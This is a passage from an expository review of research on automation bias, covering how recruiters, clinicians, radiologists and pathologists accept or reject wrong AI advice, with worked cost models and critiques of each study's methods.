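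Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. Dell'Acqua's instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did. Because recruiters knew the AI's quality from the start, the experiment is better evidence of how people deliberately choose their effort than of how habits form through experience.

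Recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of generative AI in hiring, described something closer to habit. They said AI often produced worse work than they could do themselves, so they probably hadn't overrated its writing, but they often used it anyway. Some had embarrassed themselves by sending AI-written messages without even a cursory review. They justified using AI mainly on grounds of efficiency or profit, especially given the risk of falling behind competitors.

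### When skipping a check is reasonable

Saving time can be a good reason not to check. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of checking.

Dell'Acqua uses a special case of this rule in his mathematical model. He assumes that effort always reveals the right answer and sets the loss from a wrong decision at 1. If the effort of examining a candidate is equivalent to a loss of 0.1, a recruiter examines candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and accepts the AI's recommendation on the rest. A more precise AI moves more candidates towards 0% or 100%, so the recruiter examines fewer. In the model, a better AI can therefore lead to worse joint decisions. But the assumption that effort always reveals the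 right answer fits the experiment poorly, since unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time.

Suppose a clerk approves invoices that software has read. A check costs £1 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs £100. If the software misreads 2% of invoices, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £100 = £1.60, so the clerk should check. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, a check saves only 80p and is no longer worth making. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%. The table shows the result for 1,000 invoices.

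| Error rate | Clerk checks | Uncaught errors | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 4 | £1,000 | £400 | £1,400 |
| 2% | None | 20 | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 1% | All | 2 | £1,000 | £200 | £1,200 |
| 1% | None | 10 | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

After the upgrade, the software makes half as many mistakes and the clerk reasonably stops checking, so uncaught errors rise from four to ten. A rise in accepted errors therefore doesn't prove bad judgment.

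The rule also differs from a standard that Mikhaylova and colleagues describe as widely accepted, which is that people should rely on a machine about as often as it is right. If the clerk can't tell which invoices are suspicious, checking a random 2% of them would catch about one error in every 3,000 invoices. In that case, the clerk should check either all of them or none. Mikhaylova and colleagues acknowledge that matching reliance to accuracy works only if people know which outputs to doubt.

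The rule can mislead people who misjudge the error rate, and experience is a poor way to estimate that rate when errors are rare. A run of 100 correct invoices has a 37% chance of occurring if the error rate is 1% and a 13% chance if it is 2%, so the clerk could easily see one in either case. Someone who stops checking also stops finding errors, which makes the machine seem even more reliable. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which correct advice builds trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences encourages people to check even less.

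An average error rate can also hide large differences between cases. The diagnostic machine in the earlier example is wrong about 10% of patients overall, but 99 of its 108 warnings are false, and it is wrong about only one of the 892 patients it does not flag. A doctor who applies the 10% figure to every patient will check the warnings too little and the unflagged patients too much.

People may also skip worthwhile checks when someone else bears most of the loss. If an uncaught error would cost the clerk only £10, a check is worth 16p to the clerk at the 2% error rate, and the clerk will skip it at the employer's expense. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, a recruiter could earn at most $20 for accuracy over 32 decisions. That is about 63 cents per decision, which is worth less than a minute of the average recruiter's time. In real hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant also loses out and has no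 say in how carefully anyone checks.

The rule also assumes a fixed chance of catching an error, but that chance may depend on practice. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 80% to 50% through lack of practice, the break-even error rate would rise from 1.25% to 2%. Each skipped check might look sensible but make later checks less useful. Limited evidence from Manzey and colleagues suggests that skills do fade without practice. Students who had worked with an aid that also carried out the repairs were slightly worse at controlling the oxygen level by hand than at the start, while students whose aids did less had improved. The first group's ability to diagnose faults, which they had kept using to check the aid, did not decline. Researchers have since reported a loss of unaided skill among endoscopists who worked with AI.

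### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

People may become less likely to catch each error as a machine makes fewer of them. Suppose a checker suspects an error in 90% of wrong outputs and, through misreading, in 5% of correct ones. If 20% of outputs are wrong, 82% of the suspected errors are real. If only 1% are wrong, 15% are real, and the rest are the checker's own mistakes. The checker then has good reason to dismiss a suspected error as a misreading. Rare errors also give the checker fewer chances to learn what an error looks like, and someone who expects a normal reading may see one even when the reading is abnormal.

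The value of checking therefore falls faster than the error rate. In the invoice example, halving the error rate alone would cut the value of a check from £1.60 to 80p. If the catch rate also fell from 80% to 60%, the value would drop to 60p.

Most experiments on AI advice use much higher error rates, often between 20% and 50%. The physicians given faulty ChatGPT suggestions, for example, saw errors in three of six cases. Experimenters use high rates because a machine that errs 1% of the time would produce only about ten errors in 1,000 cases. Some real systems err almost as often as those in the experiments. The better AI in the recruiter experiment was the most accurate that any of about 400 software engineers had built for the task, and it was wrong 15% of the time. But many automated systems in daily use are far more reliable.

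When errors are frequent in an experiment, participants may discover the machine's first mistake within a few cases, and the experimenter is then measuring people who already know that it fails. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm, but 22% overlooked the second. In a workplace where failures come months apart, each one may catch people almost as unprepared as the first. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how likely people are to accept any particular error from a reliable system, although participants with little at stake may check less than professionals would.

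These experiments can also exaggerate the total harm. People who accept 40% of wrong advice from a machine that errs half the time make 20 bad decisions in every 100, while people who accept 80% of wrong advice from a machine that errs 1% of the time make fewer than one. The experiments may also overstate how well remedies work. A reminder to check may work well in an experiment where a third of the answers are wrong, but lose its effect in a hospital where 99 checks out of 100 find no error.

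## Whether trust in AI predicts accepting its errors

If people accept a machine's errors because they trust it too much, those who trust it most should accept the most errors. Testing this requires measuring both how much people trust the machine and what they do when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 140 studies that Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through people's own ratings.

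### Trust as an attitude

The definition of trust given earlier follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, but leaves out their requirement that the person have something to lose. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to rely on someone, or as a state that results from relying on them. Lee and See separate trust from intention and reliance, using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller but still work by hand if switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

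People can also rely on a machine they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software was especially reliable at predicting people's behavior. They preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Such a judge might accept many of the software's errors and would learn nothing new from a course on its limitations.

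Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trusting the machine more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. Lee and See also assess trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes, so someone who trusts a 60% accurate system almost as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions or moments. The Berlin students who learned to watch for missed alarms but still accepted wrong diagnoses had fairly specific trust, if it was their trust that had changed.

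### What the questionnaires predict

The best-known complacency questionnaire, from 1993, asks people how far they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. In *Individual differences in monitoring failures of automation*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave it to 24 people, who then had to catch malfunctions that an automated monitor missed during a simulated flying task. Among those with high scores, people who scored higher tended to catch fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42). If half of the participants, or 12 people, counted as high scorers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

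The same experiment also produced the opposite result when the automation's reliability was constant. Lee and See report that people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people with low scores caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, as some research on trust between people has found. But the 24 participants were divided by both score and type of automation, so each percentage probably describes only about six people, too few to establish whether the questionnaire works.

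The 1993 questions are mostly about whether automation is good, and someone can admire autopilots and still keep an eye on them. A revised questionnaire from 2019 includes statements about monitoring, such as that constantly monitoring an automated system is a waste of time. Among 475 online respondents, those who agreed more with such statements expected to monitor less in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car (a correlation of −0.38). A general tendency to trust machines had a weaker link with expected monitoring (−0.15), and the 1993 scale had almost none (−0.08). This suggests that opinions about checking predict monitoring better than opinions about machines do. However, the new statements and the imagined situations measure nearly the same thing, and nobody observed what these people would actually do.

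The wider evidence also points to a weak link between trust and dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found the average correlation across people was "quite low". In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their dependence on the machine.

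Trust may affect how people use AI even if the correlation across people is low. One person's 5 on a seven-point scale may be another person's 4, and if everyone in an experiment trusts the machine about equally, their ratings can't explain why some of them follow it more. Eye movements are better evidence that attitudes affect checking. Across three experiments, people who thought more highly of an automated system's performance looked at it less often. The questionnaires are therefore a poor way to identify staff who will miss errors, but a rise in one person's trust could still make that person check less.

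### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and acceptance for each piece of advice. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged AI recommendations on 21 short fictional cases. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants read about a patient, saw a diagnosis and recommendation generated with ChatGPT, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right, and gained or lost ten points.

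| | Accepted | Rejected or no answer | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 568 | 112 | 84% |
| Wrong advice | 374 | 374 | 50% |

Participants' trust ratings, averaged over the three questions, were 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong advice than for right advice, after adjustment for case difficulty and other factors. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily reject wrong advice when they trust it less.

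These totals could arise even if no nurse sensed that something was wrong and accepted the advice anyway. Suppose everyone who accepted a recommendation rated their trust in it 5 and everyone who rejected it rated it 3. Average trust would then be 4.7 for right advice and 4.0 for wrong advice, a difference of 0.7, which is close to the one in the study. About half the participants would have accepted each wrong recommendation without suspecting an error, and the rest would have distrusted and rejected it. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them.

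The averages for trust and acceptance don't conflict much either. In the study's statistical model, a typical nurse judging one of the easier cases gave wrong advice a trust score of about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, so accepting half of that advice is not very strange. Acceptance also separated right advice from wrong at least as well as trust did. The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations for acceptance and 0.4 for trust, although the comparison is rough because only the trust figure is adjusted.

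The trust ratings were not independent of the decisions, either. One of the three questions asked how likely the participant was to act on the advice, which is close to asking whether they had accepted it. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so those who had just accepted the advice may have felt some pressure to report trust. Testing whether trust leads to acceptance would require measuring trust before each decision and comparing the two for the same person.

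Participants' general trust in AI before the first case had no clear link with how much they trusted particular recommendations, once the analysis adjusted for other characteristics. Their initial wish to use AI in their work was linked with that trust. An exploratory analysis found that wrong advice lowered trust more among participants with over ten years' experience, and less on cases that participants found difficult. If larger studies confirm this, it would suggest that people need enough knowledge to see what is wrong with a recommendation before they can distrust it.

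The 50% figure is uncertain because participants came from a company that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody verified that they were nurses or physicians. People who were not clinicians, or who hurried, would probably have caught fewer errors. The analysis included 68 of the 113 people who took part, and the researchers could not tell how many of the other 45 were ineligible and how many had not finished. Nurses also do not usually make such diagnoses alone. Participants never judged the cases without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 374 errors they would have made anyway.

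The AI was right only 48% of the time, but participants accepted 66% of its recommendations, so they relied on it too often. They still made the right choice in 66% of cases, which was better than accepting everything (48%) or rejecting everything (52%). Because errors were common and participants got feedback after every case, they had more warning than clinicians using a reliable system would get. The study provides only slight evidence on whether that warning mattered. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it, a smaller share than the average for wrong advice. But a run of four is short, and that error may have been easier to spot.

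The missing answers matter less. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and participants gave no decision on 50 recommendations, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without those 50, participants accepted 52% of wrong advice instead of 50%. If they had accepted all 24 wrong recommendations among the 50, the figure would be 53%. Leaving out the missing answers has more effect on how often participants appeared to reject right advice, which falls from 16% to 13%.

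### Confidence and critical thinking at work

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

The attitude account predicts the first result, but the survey measured only what people said about their thinking. People can be wrong about what they checked, as were the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of a fire. Workers who like to think of themselves as careful may also report more doubts about AI and more critical thinking, whatever they actually do. And, as with Skitka's students, not checking could cause the confidence.

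Less critical thinking also doesn't necessarily mean overreliance, since some tasks, such as alphabetizing a list, need little checking. To identify overreliance, the researchers would have needed to know which outputs were wrong and whether the workers had used them. The result on self-confidence suggests that checking depends on more than trust in the machine. People may make more effort to check when they expect to be able to find and fix a mistake.

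### People who abandon an algorithm after it errs

People also trust some machines too little. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model err were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

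Other researchers have found the reverse, which they call algorithm appreciation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how both can happen. In its first experiment, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each one, the students learned the correct answer.

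On questions where the assistant disagreed with the student, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of students in the first discussion and 35% in the fourth, while the one that was always right went from 80% to 95%. Although the students were learning whom to believe, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. These students later rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

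There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparently wide gap between attitude and behaviour. First, the fifth question was one that each student had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer to such a question by chance. The assistant always disagreed with the student's answer on this question, so its advice was right for about half of the students, and the 61% is not a rate of accepting errors. Second, the students gave their ratings after learning the answer to the fifth question, when some had just found out that the assistant had misled them again.

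How often an assistant erred also seemed to have little effect on students' stated willingness to follow it. They gave the one that was always right 4.1 out of 7 and the one that was right half the time 3.9, although they had noticed that the second made more mistakes.

Across the experiments without feedback, people did not learn to tell good assistants from bad ones. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. In another experiment, which included feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

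People seem to become averse to a model only when they can see its errors. Dietvorst and his co-authors showed participants how the model's forecasts had turned out, while a doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong, if at all. A high opinion of machines could lead both to accepting their errors and to aversion. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect has little reason to check it, and may be more disappointed by its first visible mistake than someone who expected mistakes.

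Both problems can also occur at once. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong advice and failed to accept about a sixth of the right advice, because they could only partly tell one from the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person's overall level of trust can exactly match the machine's average accuracy without helping them do either.

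Lowering trust can lead people who cannot tell good advice from bad to make more mistakes overall. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts 90% of its answers at random will accept 18 wrong ones and reject eight right ones, making 26 mistakes. If a warning lowers the acceptance rate to 60%, that person will accept 12 wrong answers and reject 32 right ones, making 44 mistakes. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers accepted would conclude that the warning had worked.

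Trust may still help to explain who accepts errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments at Wharton, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. But Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were best at resisting persuasion. The fast-thinking account predicts this more directly than the attitude account does, because people who like working through a problem are less likely to stop at the first answer they see, whatever they think of the AI that gave it.

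## Radiologists and pathologists shown wrong image readings

If people accept wrong AI advice mainly because they can't see what is wrong with it, expertise should protect them. Medical images are a good test of this because the evidence against the advice is already on the screen. A specialist can look at a mammogram and disagree with the AI, while someone who can't read one has little choice but to accept the advice.

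The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested, though the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

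| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 mammograms wrong. But they did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many they would have misjudged anyway. Even with a correct suggestion, radiologists chose the wrong category about one time in five, so the task was not easy.

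The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as months of good results from a real product might. But they were misleading, because a system that errs 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting its first ten cases right. Some of the radiologists' deference was therefore reasonable given the unrepresentative cases they had seen.

Simulating the AI let the researchers choose the errors and show every radiologist the same ones, but real systems may make different errors. Radiologists who work with a real product can also learn which kinds of image it handles badly, whereas the simulated AI had no such pattern to learn.

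### What experience changes

The very experienced radiologists may have given the AI less weight than their colleagues did, or they may have given it just as much weight but read the images more accurately to begin with. An experiment that also measures how accurately each group reads without AI can distinguish these explanations.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, with invented AI probabilities that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. The table shows their accuracy on those three.

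| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong AI advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students, but much of this apparent protection came from their being well ahead without the advice. Their accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points than anyone else's. Proportionally, they lost about a third of their accuracy and the students lost about half. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced participants more often, which is true of the proportional loss but not of the loss in percentage points.

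Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls). When the AI marked harmless structures as aneurysms, the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, probably by three people.

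### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Experienced people may also resist wrong advice simply because they resist all advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatology professionals to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, participants saw a simulated AI's rating beside their own and could change their answer. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. It was wrong on five of the pictures.

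Dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues made far more errors by ignoring correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. In 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer in 82 of them (14%). In another 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). Some of these wrong first answers were closer to indecision than error, because the study counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. Still, the advice raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

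The more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less, whether it was right or wrong, so it misled them less often but also corrected them less often. Experience apparently made them more resistant to advice, but no better at judging which advice to reject. Accuracy rose by similar amounts with the AI, from 63.5% to 64.3% among people with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the rest.

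Consistent with the attitude account, trust predicted reliance here, but only weakly, explaining about 6% of the variation in how far people moved towards the AI's rating. Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24% of the variation in how often people accepted corrections, but their test statistic implies about 6% for that too. Need for cognition, which had helped people resist persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, made no detectable difference.

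### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the pathology experiment described earlier, in which 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with estimates from a real AI. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

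Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count harmful changes, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA test. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without.

Time pressure did seem to make these errors worse. The 19 wrong estimates that experts made without the countdown were off by 19.4 points on average, and the 19 they made with it were off by 27.8. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though their data don't firmly support either claim. The errors varied so widely that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five, and they acknowledge that 38 cases may be too few to reveal a change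 in frequency.

There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. On an index from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (copying it), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

### How far the AI's number pulls an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that someone has seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues modelled it as a weighted average:

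final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight the person gives the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and w is 0.44. The final estimate is then 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The expert has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate, but far enough to put the sample above the 25% threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of this model in which the two weights need not add up to 1. Across all 560 assisted estimates, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. In the example, that difference would move the final estimate from 28.2% to 29.6%. A shift that small would seldom move an estimate across the threshold, which fits the unchanged frequency of errors. It is also too small to explain why the errors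 were about eight points worse under time pressure, because the extra weight would add only about four points even if the expert and the AI were 60 points apart.

The model may overstate the AI's influence. Suppose 50% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and an expert who first estimated 30% looks again two weeks later and estimates 45%. If the AI's estimate was 50%, the model will count the improvement as the AI's influence. Some of the 38 overturned judgments could also reflect ordinary variation, since an expert who wavers between 24% and 26% can cross the threshold without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

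Moving towards advice isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving advice about half the weight is reasonable. The experts were close to that, and their accuracy improved. More worryingly, they still gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate. The weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

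As with the dermatologists, reliance on the AI fell with experience, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may therefore underuse accurate advice. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less.

Some designers try to reduce anchoring by having people reach their own judgment before they see the AI's, but this seems to have helped very little in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they gave up a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 (34%), although the two counts do not measure quite the same thing.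 The two most experienced radiologists still followed 30% of the altered recommendations that they saw first, compared with 42% for the two least experienced.

Pesapane's team also tested heat maps, coloured overlays showing the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. With these, the two rates fell to 18% and 17%. But the radiologists always saw the heat maps in the last round, after they had already read the same mammograms twice. The heat maps may also have revealed which recommendations had been altered. If they came from the AI's original analysis, they would have matched its original recommendation instead of the altered one, whereas the heat map for a real AI mistake might support the mistake.

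### Where readers look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists to see whether AI changed how they searched 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked closely at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). They also became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, and their reading time did not clearly change.

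Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. That is true if the AI marks the right places, but a narrower search could miss a cancer that the AI has not marked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers recognised that AI marks might influence where readers look in a way that raises concerns about automation bias.

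Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI. They are therefore unlikely to have made these omission errors because months of fruitless checking had led them to stop checking.

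On these mammograms, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often with AI, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one fixation. Taib and colleagues interpret it as reduced search effort, but it seems too small to explain so many missed cancers unless the lost fixations were the ones needed to find them. The average rate also doesn't show whether readers never looked at the cancer (weak automation bias) or looked at it and dismissed it (strong automation bias).

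Surprisingly, the readers became more accurate on 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% with the AI's help and 21% without it. One of these mammograms, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers were following the AI's advice here too, and the advice was fairly good, although Taib and colleagues counted every mark on a healthy breast as a false alarm.

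Both changes could also mean that readers were less inclined to call anything suspicious in the second round. All ten read the mammograms alone first, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the cases again. Having half of them start with the AI would have helped to separate the two.

Image readers' own accounts suggest that they follow AI advice for more than one reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents said they sometimes changed a mammogram's category because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

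### Why the rates differ so much

Three of these experiments counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, but the rate depends heavily on what one divides by.

| | Judgments overturned | Share of all assisted judgments | Share of judgments with wrong advice | Share of initially correct judgments with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% | – | – |
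| Küper and colleagues | 82 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 174 | 3.2% | 22.4% | 54.0% |

As a share of all assisted judgments, the pathologists gave up correct answers twice as often as the Swedish doctors and students. But when the AI disagreed with a correct answer, the Swedish participants abandoned that answer more than half the time. Their overall rate looks low because the AI was wrong on only three of 21 photographs, while the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. Dratsch and colleagues' figures don't belong in the table, because they measure final accuracy rather than changes of mind.

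The dermatologists and the Swedish participants still differ greatly on the same measure, 14% against 54%. The difficulty of the photographs is probably one reason. Without AI, the Swedish participants were right only 41% of the time on the three misleading photographs, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three diagnoses. Many of their correct answers may have been guesses, and participants who were guessing had good reason to defer to the AI.

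The procedures also differed. Each dermatologist saw the AI's rating immediately after answering, with their own rating still on the screen, so they could just keep it. The Swedish participants made a new diagnosis after going through all 21 photographs, and may not have remembered their earlier one. They changed 9% of their correct answers to wrong ones even when the AI agreed with them, compared with 0.2% for the dermatologists. Some of the 174 changes were therefore probably due to inconsistency, not the AI. The dermatologists also knew that the AI made mistakes, but the Swedish participants had no information about its accuracy.

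None of these rates applies directly to a clinic, where both cancers and AI errors are usually much rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but they found more overall with its help.

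## Doctors trained in AI who were given wrong diagnoses

Experience in reading images only partly protected people from wrong advice. Knowing how AI fails might protect them better, because doctors who have learned that chatbots make confident mistakes have a reason to check. Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) gave wrong chatbot diagnoses to doctors who had taken a course on using AI critically. Patel's newsletter describes this trial, which was later published in *NEJM AI*.

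The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to 22 of the doctors, while the other 22 had recommendations without errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

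| | All advice correct | Three of six wrong | Difference in points | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, which excludes zero.

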